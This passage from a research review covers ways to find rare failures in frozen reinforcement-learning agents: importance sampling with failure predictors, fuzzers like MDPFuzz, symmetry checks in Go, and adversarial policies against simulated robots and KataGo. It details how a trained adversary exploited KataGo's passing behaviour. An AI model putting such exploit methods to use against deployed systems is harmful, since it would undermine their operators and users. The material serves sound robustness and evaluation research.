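Of 2,000 guided tests, about 1,005 begin from hard starts, and these should produce about 10 failures. Ten failures give an estimated failure rate of 10 × 0.0199/2,000, or about 1 in 10,000, which is close to the true rate. With 2,000 random tests, there is an 82 percent chance of finding no failures. Random testing would need about 25 times as many tests as guided testing to estimate the rate with the same variance.

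Sending half the tests to starts that almost never fail helps keep the estimate's variance low. Choosing starts in direct proportion to their danger, without the square root, would send 99 percent of the tests to hard starts and give each easy start a weight of about 101. A rare failure on an easy start would then distort the estimate so much that its variance would be exactly the same as under random testing.

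A tester can't list every possible track or pose and calculate *q* for each. Instead, Uesato and colleagues draw ordinary starts at random and keep each with probability √*f*(*x*), so the kept starts follow *q*. The weight for each kept start is the average of √*f* over ordinary starts, divided by √*f*(*x*). They estimate this average by running only the predictor on a large random sample of ordinary starts.

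Uesato and colleagues then measured how many episodes it took to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, 95 percent of the time. For driving, it took 750 episodes with the predictor and 11,000 with random testing. For the humanoid, it took 15,000 and 510,000. Random testing of the humanoid took more episodes than training it had. The predictor reduced the number of episodes roughly 15-fold for driving and 34-fold for the humanoid. These reductions are much smaller than in the search for a first failure, because an estimate has to cover every kind of failure that contributes much to the total, while a search can stop at any failure.

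### Choosing among 50 checkpoints

Testers can also use these estimates to decide which checkpoint to keep. Uesato and colleagues took 50 checkpoints of the humanoid from all but the earliest part of its training. After random testing, 36 had never fallen, so they could only choose among those at random. With the predictor, they soon found failures in the weak checkpoints and chose a checkpoint more than three times as reliable as the one chosen through random testing.

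To measure each checkpoint's reliability, Uesato and colleagues ran 160,000 random episodes on every one, using 231 days of processor time. Reliability did not improve steadily during training, and the last checkpoint was not especially safe. This is unusual, because average reward normally rises during training. They suggest that failures occur too rarely during training for the procedure to reduce them effectively. Developers who always release their newest checkpoint may therefore be passing over a safer one they have already saved.

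### Do earlier versions fail in related ways?

The predictor learned mostly from weaker versions and still found failures in the strong one, which is some evidence that weak and strong versions fail in related ways. A simpler experiment by Uesato and colleagues shows that the relationship is loose. They reran the humanoid on the starts that had caused failures in training, most recent first. Finding a first failure took a median of about 10,000 episodes, one-eleventh as many as random testing needed but about 300 times as many as the predictor needed. For one of the five humanoids, none of the old starts caused a failure. The robots had learned to handle most of the exact poses that once made them fall, but not all of the similar ones.

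In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) tried the method on a simulated parking task, walking humanoid and self-driving car. Out of 100 test cases, random testing produced about one failure in each task. A version of Uesato and colleagues' search produced 13 in parking and 5 in driving, but only about 1 for the humanoid. Biagiola and Tonella conclude that failures during training are informative about the final system, and the evidence is fairly strong for parking and driving.

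They also tested systems trained on easier versions of the tasks. Replaying old failures did no better than random testing for parking and the humanoid. However, they found 3 failures in parking, 12 for the humanoid and 10 in driving by using a predictor that had learned how close each training episode came to failure, measured, for example, by how far the car strayed from the middle of the road. This suggests that near misses can still help testers find failures when the old failures no longer do.

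The amount of early training to leave out of the log also varied by task. The best predictors excluded the first 50 percent of training for parking, 30 percent for driving and 10 percent for the humanoid.

In the most direct check, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, reran most of the logged training cases from the same three tasks with the final system. The result changed in 2 percent of the parking cases, 8 percent of the humanoid cases and 10 percent of the driving cases. Most logged cases were successes to begin with, so these overall rates can be low even if many of the failures changed. Their counts imply that the final system succeeded on about 60 percent of the old failures in parking and for the humanoid, and on nearly 40 percent in driving.

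The old failures still helped predict where the new ones would be. In parking, about 40 percent of the cases logged as failures failed again, while fewer than 1 percent of those logged as successes failed. For the humanoid, the figures were about 41 and 4 percent, and for driving, about 62 and 6 percent. Xu and colleagues ran each case only once, so some of the outcomes changed by chance.

Outdated results also did little harm to the predictors. Xu and colleagues scored each predictor by the chance that it ranks a random failure above a random success, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simple predictor like Biagiola and Tonella's had modest scores against both the logged results from earlier versions of the system and the new results from the final version. It scored 0.65 and then 0.68 for parking, 0.71 both times for the humanoid, and 0.70 and then 0.69 for driving.

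This supports the assumption for fairly common failures. The final systems failed in 1 to 13 percent of the logged cases, at least a thousand times as often as Uesato and colleagues' humanoid. Nobody has rerun a log in this way for failures as rare as the humanoid's. In Go, KataGo checkpoints from different stages of training do not all have the same weaknesses, which is another reason for caution.

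### Newer predictors

DreamTest, the predictor that Xu and colleagues built, learns from the step-by-step record of each training episode, while the simpler predictors use only the start and the outcome. Given a new start, it generates several imagined episodes, predicting the system's actions and their consequences, then averages the predicted chance of failure across them. Against the new results, it scored about 0.82 for parking, 0.80 for the humanoid and 0.83 for driving. Halving the length of the imagined episodes reduced its accuracy in all three tasks.

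Xu and colleagues compared the predictors by giving each a budget of 50 simulator runs and counting the new failures. They excluded exact copies of starts already listed as failures in the training log. The simple predictor, used in a search much like that of Uesato and colleagues, led to an average of 2.7 new failures for parking, 14.3 for the humanoid and 6.4 for driving. DreamTest led to 6.6, 21.5 and 12.2. Random testing found fewer than one each for parking and driving, and at most four for the humanoid.

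These gains are far below the 3,100-fold speedup that Uesato and colleagues measured on their humanoid, mainly because there was less room for improvement. If one start in 15 leads to failure, even a perfect predictor can't do more than 15 times better than random testing.

Counting only new failures matters because some searches start from a known failure and make small changes to it, which can reproduce known cases. For driving, one such search with DreamTest produced an average of 36.8 failures in 50 runs, but 33 of them were exact copies of known cases. Biagiola and Tonella's most productive search in driving, with 42 failures out of 100, also started from known failures, so its total may include many copies. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) addresses near copies by also rewarding the search when its test cases differ from one another. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, that method found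 5.7 new failures for parking, while DreamTest's best search found 14.5.

He and colleagues depend less on old checkpoints because, as they improve a robot's policy, they retrain their predictor on new episodes from the current version. For the four-legged robot, the predictor also chooses bumps and dips in the ground throughout the run as the robot walks. In about 120,000 guided runs, the original policy failed at least 681 times, while ordinary runs would have produced about 43 failures. Retraining loses some of the efficiency that Uesato and colleagues gained by reusing old data, but it keeps the predictor's examples up to date.

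### When the predictor misses a kind of failure

Testers who overlook one kind of failure can still find another, but their estimate of the failure rate will be wrong, possibly with no sign of trouble. Arief, Huang and colleagues proved this in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) for a case where a single number describes the start. Suppose that number follows a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the system fails whenever the number is above 4 or below −3. Failures below −3 occur about once in 740 starts, and failures above 4 about once in 32,000.

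A tester who knows only about the failures above 4 might draw test cases from a bell curve centered on 4. About half of those tests will fail, and after weighting, the estimate will settle at 1 in 32,000, although the true rate is over 40 times higher. A case below −3 would reveal the problem because its weight would be enormous, but the chance of drawing one is about one in a trillion per test. Until that happens, the results will look consistent and the usual calculation of sampling error will be misleadingly small.

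Uesato and colleagues argue that their predictor covered all the important failures, because otherwise their estimates would have varied wildly. Arief and colleagues' result shows that steady estimates alone can't establish this. Uesato and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing their estimates with the true rates, which they measured with 5 million random episodes for driving and 20 million for the humanoid. But a tester who could run that many random episodes would not need the predictor.

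People who test language models face the same problem. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that an estimate can collapse if the tester rarely samples some of the outputs that matter, even when the tests produce plenty of failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) considers forecasts based on how close a model comes to failing in ordinary tests. These forecasts tend to be too low when real use includes a rare kind of input that the tests lack.

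A partial remedy is to include some ordinary cases. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, draw a fraction α of their tests from the suspected danger zone and the rest from ordinary use. No result can then have a weight above 1/(1 − α), which is 2 if half the tests are ordinary. With that split, 10,000 tests in the bell-curve example would include 5,000 ordinary ones, and about seven of those would fall below −3 and expose the missing failures.

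Capping the weights also lets Dietrich and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the failure rate that holds with a chosen confidence for any number of tests. With confidence 1 − β, the true rate is at most

*m* + √(2*V* ln(2/β)/*N*) + 7*W* ln(2/β)/(3(*N* − 1))

where *N* is the number of tests, *m* is the average weighted result, *V* is the variance of those results, and *W* is the largest possible weight. In their simulation of a car braking behind another, this bound approached the true rate faster than the standard bound for random testing. It is a poor choice when the tests find nothing. With half the tests ordinary and no failures, the 95 percent bound is about 17/*N*, compared with 3/*N* for purely random testing.

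Uneven weights also make a set of tests less informative than its size suggests. Statisticians measure this loss with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. He and colleagues ran 50 trials on a real robot arm that had to put a banana on a plate. The effective sample size was 12.4, so the 50 trials were about as informative as 12 equally weighted ones. The estimated failure rate of the original policy was 11 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 6 to 17 percent. That interval covers chance variation between trials but not mistakes in the predictor.

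Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones and using the random estimate if the random tests find several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing compared with random testing alone. If the predictor completely misses a kind of failure, random tests are slow to reveal it. Even if 10,000 of them find nothing, by the rule of three such failures could still occur in up to 3 of every 10,000 ordinary episodes.

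## Which starting positions should be tested, and what counts as a failure?

The failure predictors of Uesato and colleagues learn from a training log, which a tester who has only downloaded the finished program usually lacks. Software-testing researchers have developed ways to search a frozen agent's starting conditions without a training log. An agent is any system that chooses actions, such as a game player or a robot controller. The researchers have mostly tried these methods on simulated cars, robots and simple control tasks. Similar searches are possible in board games, because a tester can load any position into a frozen Go program instead of starting from an empty board.

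### Fuzzing

Fuzzing means changing test cases at random and keeping the promising ones as material for further changes. Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021), in *MDPFuzz*, built a fuzzer for agents that act step by step. It starts with a pool of random starts, runs the agent on each one and on a slightly altered copy, and calculates

sensitivity = |R(*s*) − R(*s* + δ)| / ‖δ‖

where R is the total reward the agent earns from a start, δ is the alteration and ‖δ‖ is its size. High sensitivity means that a small change in the start makes a large difference to the outcome.

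MDPFuzz then picks starts from the pool in proportion to their sensitivity. If three starts have sensitivities of 6, 3 and 1, they get 60, 30 and 10 percent of the picks. MDPFuzz randomly alters the chosen start and runs the agent from there. If the agent crashes, MDPFuzz records the altered start as a failure. Otherwise, it adds the altered start to the pool if the agent earned less reward than before or went through a sequence of situations unlike those in earlier runs. Pang and colleagues call this second property freshness.

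In the driving simulator Pang and colleagues used, a start consists of the positions and angles of 100 vehicles. In 12 hours, MDPFuzz found about 162 collisions in 3,500 tests of one driving agent. It found about 136 collisions in 162,000 tests of a neural network that steers aircraft away from each other. Pang and colleagues reported that MDPFuzz found more crashes with the freshness rule than without it.

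Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues could not confirm that last result in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2024). They found serious bugs in the original code. In one task, the code stored a reference to each start instead of a copy, so the pool filled up with situations from the ends of runs. For most tasks, the version without freshness was missing from the code. They suspect that the original comparison used a version that still calculated freshness but ignored it, which would have wasted much of its 12 hours.

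They rewrote both versions and ran 5,000 tests with each on seven tasks. The simpler version found at least as many failures as the other on every task, and 175 percent more for the aircraft network. Calculating freshness often took longer than running the agent.

Both fuzzers beat random testing on six of the seven tasks. On the seventh, Lunar Lander, where an agent lands a spacecraft, all three methods found about the same number of failures. This agent failed in only about 0.5 percent of cases, the lowest rate of the seven. Mazouni and colleagues tested it from 4 million evenly spaced starts and found that its failures were clustered, which ought to favor a fuzzer. Fuzzing may also have little advantage over random testing on a strong game player, whose failures may be much rarer still.

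### Breeding test cases

In *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022) combined parts of earlier runs using a tool called STARLA. It runs a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects the best candidates, then mixes and alters them. Each candidate is a whole episode, and a learned failure predictor helps score it.

STARLA mixes two episodes by finding a moment in one where the agent's value estimate for each action nearly matches its estimate at some moment in the other. It then joins the first episode up to that point to the rest of the second. It doesn't run the combined episode, which saves simulation time, but the episode may be impossible, so STARLA replays the best candidates at the end and discards any that the agent would not follow.

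In Cart-Pole, where an agent moves a cart to balance a pole on it, STARLA found an average of 2,367 failures, while random testing found 1,789 with the same number of episodes. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, the averages were 466 and 390. Both agents were fairly weak. The Cart-Pole agent failed in about a third of random episodes, so no search could have found more than about three times as many failures as random testing.

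### Why reward stops guiding the search

Fuzzers and genetic searches usually treat low reward as a sign that failure is near. This works if reward falls gradually as the starting positions get harder. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, show how reward stops being a useful guide once an agent is good. Their Cart-Pole agent earns 1 point for each step it keeps the pole up, and an episode ends after 500 steps. Every successful run scores 500, whether the agent nearly dropped the pole or never came close, so a search can't use reward to tell which of two successful starting positions is closer to a failure.

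Following low reward can also lead a search away from the failures. In Lunar Lander, the failures lie toward one corner of the range of starting positions, but some of the lowest rewards among successful runs come from the middle.

The same problem arises in Go when a program is scored only on wins and losses. If it wins from every position in the pool, every reward is 1. A tester could use the final margin or the value head's estimate instead, but KataGo may misjudge the positions the tester is looking for.

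### Spreading tests evenly

Lin and colleagues' method, Prior Random Testing, spreads tests evenly over the possible starts but begins where the task looks hardest. It describes each start by a list of numbers, such as the cart's position and speed, and doesn't use reward.

1. For each number, the tester decides which value makes the task hardest. In Cart-Pole these are the ends of the range, because the cart then starts far from the center or moving fast.
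2. The method chooses the first start at random.
3. For each number, it sorts the values used so far and finds the point farthest from all of them. It picks the number with the most room relative to its range and gives the new start a value at or near that point.
4. It keeps only the earlier starts whose value for that number is closest to the new one, then repeats step 3 for the remaining numbers until the new start is complete.
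5. If the hardest value is somewhere other than the ends of the range, it shifts the finished starts so that the ends land there.

Lin and colleagues illustrate step 3 with a single number between 0 and 1 and earlier tests at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The next test goes at 1, which is 0.3 away from the nearest earlier test. The midpoint of the widest gap between tests, 0.5, is only 0.2 away from its nearest test, but it becomes the most isolated point once 1 has been tested. The method reaches the ends of the range early because a point there has a neighbor on only one side.

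In Mountain Car, the hardest start seemed to be the middle of the range, with the car at rest in the valley. Step 5 therefore swaps the inside and outside of the range. For *t* between 0 and 1, it maps values in the lower half to 0.5 − *t* and values in the upper half to 1.5 − *t*, so the tests at 1 and 0.5 become tests at 0.5 and 0.

Step 4 stops the method from treating each number separately. With two numbers and 99 earlier tests, the method keeps the tenth of the tests closest in the first value, about 10, and picks a second value that fills a gap among them. It also adds a little randomness to each value, which the tester can reduce if they are confident about where the hard cases are.

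### How the methods compared

Lin and colleagues trained agents that failed in fewer than 0.5 percent of random tests, then counted how many tests each method needed to find its first failure. The table gives averages over 20 runs. CureFuzz is a fuzzer that looks for unfamiliar situations, and QD is a search that also rewards variety in the agent's behavior.

| Task | Failures per 100,000 random tests | Prior Random Testing | Random | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz | QD |
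|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 226 | 63 | 492 | 2,341 | 2,183 | 1,617 |
| Lunar Lander | 164 | 70 | 533 | 616 | 614 | 567 |
| Mountain Car | 56 | 444 | 2,177 | 96 | 1,502 | 656 |
| Humanoid robot | 112 | 525 | 1,261 | 1,268 | 1,117 | 1,789 |

Lin and colleagues report that their method cut the number of tests needed to find a failure by more than 50 percent compared with random testing. The table gives reductions of 87 percent for Cart-Pole and Lunar Lander, 80 percent for Mountain Car and 58 percent for the humanoid. The humanoid figure is probably too high. The agent failed 112 times in 100,000 tests, so random testing should take about 893 tests on average to find a first failure, but the 20 random runs averaged more than that. Measured against 893, the reduction is 41 percent.

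MDPFuzz did worse than random testing in Cart-Pole, where reward didn't help guide it toward failures, and far better than any other method in Mountain Car, where low-reward starts surround the failures. Its count of 96 tests in Mountain Car excludes the 2,000 successful runs it needed as preparation. At a failure rate of 56 in 100,000, a tester collecting those runs would have about a two-in-three chance of finding a failure before the fuzzing began.

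Unlike the other methods, Prior Random Testing also has a person telling it where to look. In Mountain Car, that person was slightly wrong because the failures were to the right of the middle, and the method lost some of its advantage. People know that a fast-moving cart is hard to balance, but it is less obvious which Go positions are hard for KataGo. Before the cyclic attack, few people would have listed rings of stones first.

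### Blocks and scattered points

Lin and colleagues then mapped the failures of nine agents, trained with eight algorithms on the three simpler tasks. Some failures formed solid blocks, mostly in the regions that the team had expected to be hard, and similar blocks appeared in the same task whatever the training algorithm. Other failures were isolated points scattered among successes.

Spacing tests evenly, rather than choosing them at random, helps much more when failures are grouped in blocks. Suppose failures fill 1 percent of a one-dimensional range. If they form a single block, 100 tests spaced 1 percent apart are certain to hit it, while 100 random tests miss it 37 percent of the time. If the same failures are scattered in thousands of tiny pieces, evenly spaced tests do about as well as random ones.

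The advantage also shrinks as starting positions become more complicated. The humanoid's starting position is described by 47 numbers, and testing every combination of just two values for each would take about 140 trillion tests. A Go board has 361 points, each of which can be empty, black or white, so no practical number of tests can cover the possible positions evenly.

### How does a tester know that a move was wrong?

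All of these searches need a rule for deciding whether the agent failed, which software testers call a test oracle. A car crash is easy to recognize, but researchers define failure differently even in simple tasks. In Cart-Pole, Lin and colleagues count a run as a failure if the pole tips too far or the cart leaves the track. Zolfagharian and colleagues count only leaving the track, on the grounds that it could cause damage, so they would not count a run where the agent drops the pole in the middle of the track.

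Reward alone is a poor way to judge whether an agent has failed. Zolfagharian and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that skips a stop sign, arrives sooner, and may score higher. They therefore distinguish functional faults, in which the agent does something unsafe, from reward faults, in which it scores too low.

In Go, the final result is the most reliable oracle, provided the tester specifies the scoring rules, but it is very coarse. If the program loses from a position it should have won, it made at least one mistake, but the result doesn't show which move was wrong. A winning program may also have made mistakes that its opponent failed to punish. If the starting position was already lost, the result can't be used to judge the program's play. Pang and colleagues avoid this last problem by testing only starts from which an ideal agent could avoid a crash. Lin and colleagues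 trained separate agents to confirm that the failures they found were avoidable.

A tester can use a deeper search to judge individual moves. Suppose a program searching with 100 visits plays move A. The tester runs it again with 10,000 visits, and it estimates a 40 percent chance of winning with move A and 65 percent with move B. The tester can record A as a mistake that lowered the estimated chance of winning by 25 percentage points. This is practical for thousands of positions, though judging each move takes 100 times as many visits as choosing it did.

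This judge can share the tested player's errors because it uses the same network. The opponents that Wang and colleagues developed beat KataGo in more than 95 percent of games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits, so even a deep search can rate highly the moves that lead to a captured ring. A program with a different network may catch some of these errors. Small endgames, like those Husna and Müller used, avoid this problem because they have exact answers.

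### Consistency checks

A tester can also find errors without knowing the right answer. A Go board is symmetric, so rotating and reflecting any position gives eight versions that must all have the same chance of winning. If the value head estimates 62 percent for one version and 48 percent for another, at least one estimate is wrong by 7 percentage points or more, because the two are 14 points apart.

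Which symmetries a tester can check depends on the rules of the game. Mirroring a chess position from left to right can change its value if either side can still castle. Swapping the colors in Go changes the position unless the tester also reverses the komi.

A network can pass such a consistency check and still be wrong, for example by misjudging a ring of stones in all eight versions of a position. Failing the check may also be harmless if the system can recover from a bad decision. Pang and colleagues forced a driving agent to steer hard left or right at random moments in runs of 100 decisions. Changing one decision never caused a collision in 1,000 runs, and changing half of them caused one in only 11.5 percent of runs. The car usually corrected itself at the next decision. Recovery is harder in Go because stones never move, so a player often cannot undo a bad move.

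### Two extra stones on a Go board

Lan and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, applied a consistency check to Go programs trained by self-play. They searched for one or two "meaningless" stones to add to a position that would affect neither the best move nor the outcome. A sound player should choose the same move with or without them. In one example, adding two such stones made KataGo switch from a good move at the edge of the board to a poor one elsewhere.

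With two extra stones, the attack succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against networks playing without search, and more than 58 percent of the time against programs that ran 50 simulations per move. Search evidently corrects some of these errors. Fifty simulations is a very light search, so these figures don't show how often the attack would work against KataGo at full strength.

The main objection is that such positions would not arise in play. Zolfagharian and colleagues make this criticism more generally of attacks that alter an agent's situation, and Pang and colleagues change only the start of a run for a similar reason. An opponent would have to use turns to place stray stones on the board. Morse estimates that a turn early in the game is worth about 14 points, so the program would have to make a large mistake just for the opponent to break even.

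The objection is a good one if the test is meant to find out whether KataGo loses games this way. It matters less for finding out what the network has learned, because the altered positions are legal, and a program that understood the original should understand them too.

### Disagreement within a team

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use inconsistency to choose tests rather than to judge them. They study teams of agents that act at the same time and share a reward. Each agent has a network that estimates the total reward it can expect after each action. Since the reward is shared, the agents' best estimates should roughly agree. For two agents, the gap at a start *s* is

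D(*s*) = |max Q₁(*s*, *a*) − max Q₂(*s*, *a*)|

where Q₁ and Q₂ are the two agents' estimates and each maximum is over that agent's own actions *a*. For larger teams, they add up the gaps between all pairs. Their method, DisQ, measures the gap in 25 ordinary episodes and sets a threshold that about 10 percent of starts exceed. It then runs only starts above the threshold. Checking a start requires no simulation, but the tester has to be able to read the agents' estimates.

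The strongest results came from a task in which one agent describes a target and another has to find it. When each agent had its own network, random testing found 1,250 failures in 25,000 episodes, a rate of 5 percent. A genetic search raised the rate to 10.8 percent, and adding DisQ to the search raised it to 22.7 percent (1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes).

DisQ didn't always help find failures. In a landmark-covering task where three agents shared one network, choosing among random starts by their gap lowered the failure rate from 5 to 3.4 percent. In a game where a knight and a wizard fight zombies, it made no real difference. When the knight and wizard shared a network, the gap never crossed the threshold in 85 percent of failed episodes. Some disagreement between agents is also reasonable, because they see different parts of the situation.

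Gross and colleagues count an episode as a failure if its reward falls in the lowest 5 percent under random testing. This makes the methods easy to compare, but even an excellent team would "fail" about 5 percent of the time. This definition also doesn't distinguish poor coordination from one agent playing badly. To check for poor coordination, they counted collisions in the landmark task with two separately trained agents. Collisions occurred in 48 percent of failed episodes and 22 percent of the others, so the low scores partly reflect poor coordination.

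### Taking moves away

In *When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026), an adversary removes one of the agent's legal actions at each decision and learns which removals increase the agent's losses most. In a simplified poker game with 40 cards, a learning agent lost 0.09 per hand with all its actions available, 0.63 with random removals and 3.00 with learned ones. Choosing the right decisions mattered more than removing many actions. In a six-card version, learned removals produced a loss of 2.32 and random ones 1.03, though both affected the same number of situations.

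Those victims and their opponents kept training during the attack, so the losses were not measured on a frozen system. Kujur also tested an agent in the six-card game that faced the removals only after training. It went from gaining 0.05 per hand to losing 0.58, compared with a loss of 2.65 when training continued. There is no matching test of random removals on the frozen agent, so it hasn't been shown that learned removals hurt it more than random ones.

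It is also unclear how much of the loss comes from the victim's own mistakes. Kujur's smallest game, Kuhn poker, has three cards, and the victim has six possible decisions with two actions each. When the adversary can restrict all six decisions, it forces every move. It makes the victim fold the highest card and call a bet with the lowest, and the victim loses about 0.98 per hand. A perfect player would do no better under those restrictions. To measure the victim's own mistakes, a tester would have to compare its result with the best possible play with the remaining actions.

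## How does a purpose-trained opponent find weaknesses in a frozen system?

A position that a tester sets up by hand may never arise in a real game. A trained opponent avoids this problem because it begins from the normal starting position and makes only legal moves. Researchers call an opponent an adversary if it is trained solely to beat one particular system, which they call the victim.

Freezing the victim makes the adversary's training much simpler. In a two-player game, the next situation depends on what both players do. Write T(*s*, *a*, *b*) for the situation that follows *s* when the adversary does *a* and the victim does *b*. If the victim's policy π is fixed, it supplies *b* in every situation, so the tester can treat it as part of the rules of a one-player game:

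T′(*s*, *a*) = T(*s*, *a*, *b*), where *b* comes from π(*s*)

The adversary can then learn by ordinary trial and error, much as a robot learns to walk under constant gravity.

### Robots that lose to an opponent on the ground

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) used this approach on simulated robots playing simple sports. Other researchers had already trained the robots by self-play for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze them and trained each adversary for 20 million steps, less than 3 percent as many. Training each adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores. The adversary could see what the victim did but not its weights. It received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie.

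In a game called You Shall Not Pass, a human-shaped runner tries to reach a finish line and another robot tries to block it. A normal blocker, trained by self-play, won 47 percent of games against the runner. The adversary won 86 percent without standing up. It dropped into a contorted position on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To test whether seeing the adversary caused the runner's falls, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's information about its opponent's position with a constant value, taken from a typical opponent at the start of the game. They changed nothing else about the runner or the adversary.

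| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the blindfolded runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal opponent | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

Seeing its opponent helps the runner against a normal blocker but hurts it badly against the adversary. The adversary therefore wins because of how the runner reacts to its posture. If the adversary won by blocking well, blindfolding the runner would have made the runner's task harder.

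Unfamiliar behavior alone doesn't explain the result either. Gleave and colleagues also tested an opponent that moved at random and one that lay limp. Both won less than 1 percent of games in You Shall Not Pass. The runner could cope with a body lying on the ground, but not with the particular postures the trained opponent had learned. The random and limp opponents did win 30 to 50 percent of games in a penalty shootout, where the kicker can miss even if the goalkeeper does nothing.

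The blocker's side could raise its win rate from 47 to 86 percent while the runner's policy stayed the same, so self-play had not reached a Nash equilibrium.

The attack worked better in some games than in others. In sumo wrestling between human-shaped robots, a player that falls over loses, so the adversary couldn't lie down. It learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead. One victim fell over while trying to tackle it in 88 percent of games, but the adversary won only 62 and 45 percent of games against two others, less than the best normal opponents did. It did much worse in sumo between four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because the adversary controls less of what the victim sees, since 15 numbers describe a four-legged robot's joints and 24 describe a human-shaped one's. Four-legged robots are also harder to knock over, so the comparison is weak evidence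 for this explanation.

They then trained the runner to beat the adversary, whose win rate fell to about 10 percent. When they froze the retrained runner and repeated the attack, a new adversary won at least as often as the old one had originally, by lying flat on the ground and tripping the runner. Fixing one weakness and repeating the attack can therefore uncover another. The same procedure later produced the more important of the two attacks on KataGo.

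Developers had missed these failures partly because of how they tested. According to MIT Technology Review, researchers test an image classifier on pictures it has not trained on, but they usually train and test reinforcement learning systems in the same environment. In a two-player game, the opponent is part of that environment.

### How the attack on KataGo works

The robots were far below human skill, so it was unclear whether a superhuman player would have similar weaknesses. Wang and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, adapted the attack to KataGo. They had gray-box access, meaning they could run KataGo's network on any position and see its output, but did not use its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much access.

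The adversary's own network was small, needing about a fiftieth of the arithmetic that KataGo's network needs for one evaluation, and it started with random weights. Starting from a copy of KataGo would have broken the rule against using its weights, and might have produced only a slightly better Go player. Random starting weights made the adversary more likely to try things that a good player would not.

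Training resembled KataGo's self-play, except that the frozen KataGo took one side of every game. Wang and colleagues call this victim-play. The adversary learned only from its own turns, because learning from KataGo's turns would have taught it to imitate KataGo. Its value head learned to predict who would win games between the adversary and KataGo. A position that any strong player would consider lost for the adversary therefore gets a high value if KataGo usually goes on to lose.

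The adversary also needs a different kind of tree search. A normal search uses the searcher's own network to predict the opponent's replies, on the assumption that the opponent will look for its best one. Wang and colleagues' search uses the standard formula on the adversary's turns, but on the victim's turns it picks a reply at random according to the move probabilities from KataGo's policy head.

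Suppose the adversary can play a safe move that gives it a 10 percent chance of winning, or set a trap that wins if KataGo ignores it and loses if KataGo defends. A normal search soon finds the defense, gives the trap almost no chance of working, and chooses the safe move. But if KataGo's policy head gives the defense a probability of 5 percent, the adversary's search gives the trap a 95 percent chance of winning and chooses it.

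This method treats KataGo as if it didn't search. Wang and colleagues also tried a more accurate version that runs KataGo's full search for every reply it considers, but this multiplies the compute required by KataGo's number of visits, so they trained with the simpler method. The adversary used 600 visits a move.

Wang and colleagues trained the adversary in stages against stronger and stronger victims, an arrangement called a curriculum, so that it would win some games from early on. It also learned a little from its losses, because KataGo's training method teaches a network to predict details such as which player will own each point. Their best adversary went through 28 stages:

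1. The adversary began against an early KataGo checkpoint with a small network and no search.
2. Once it won more than half its games, it moved on to a later checkpoint, and it reached the latest one at stage 11.
3. From stage 12, the network stayed the same and its number of visits rose from 2 to 4, 8, 16 and eventually 131,072. The adversary now had to win 75 percent of its games before moving on.

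### The pass attack

The first adversary to succeed against KataGo's latest network won 1,047 of 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. Training the adversary took about 20 days on one V100 chip, or 0.13 percent of the computing used to train KataGo.

The adversary won by securing one corner and letting KataGo surround nearly everything else. It then placed a few weak stones in KataGo's area and passed. KataGo also passed, which ended the game before KataGo had captured those stones. Under the scoring rules in use, the adversary got points for its corner, while most of KataGo's area counted for neither player because it touched stones of both colors.

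KataGo's network badly misjudged these endings. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, its value head estimated a winning chance above 99.5 percent, and the network predicted a win by about 135 points on average, when KataGo was one pass away from losing by about 86. The adversary's value head estimated the adversary's winning chance at 98.6 percent, close to the 98.8 percent of games it won, so a neural network can judge these positions correctly if it trains on them.

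KataGo judged passing so poorly that much cruder methods could beat it. Wang and colleagues wrote a simple program that played random moves near the edge of the board. It won 45 percent of its games as White against KataGo without search, usually because of the komi that White receives. A checkpoint from a quarter of the way through KataGo's training lost every game to a program that played random moves anywhere.

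A small amount of search stops all of these attacks. The crude methods hardly worked once KataGo had 4 visits a move. Even when the trained adversary simulated KataGo's search exactly, its win rate fell from 88 percent at 8 visits to 8 percent at 16, and at 32 it couldn't exploit KataGo at all.

When Wang and colleagues added a hand-written passing rule to KataGo, the adversary lost all 1,600 test games, even though KataGo played without search. This confirms that the adversary's earlier wins depended on KataGo's passing.

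Training another adversary revealed a side effect of the rule. Go has a standoff called *seki*, in which two opposing groups share their last liberties and whoever plays there first loses stones. Neither player should play there, so at the end of a game the right move is to pass. In one position, KataGo is winning by 8.5 points and would normally pass. The rule forces it to play in the seki instead, so it loses its stones there and then loses the game by 25.5 points.

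### Was the pass attack a rules technicality?

Many Go players rejected the pass attack. In *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, an online discussion of the result, they pointed out that two humans would have agreed to remove the adversary's stray stones, and KataGo would have won by a huge margin. In their view, KataGo had played correctly and lost only because of an automatic scoring rule. Some added that KataGo had trained under a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules that doesn't require a player to capture such stones.

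KataGo would have lost these games under its own training rules too. Those rules remove enemy stones only if they lie inside a group that is completely safe, meaning that the opponent couldn't capture it even with an unlimited number of moves in a row. KataGo's groups in these games were not safe in that sense. Its network also receives the scoring rules as input. One critic who had called the result an artifact of the scoring withdrew the claim after checking the definition.

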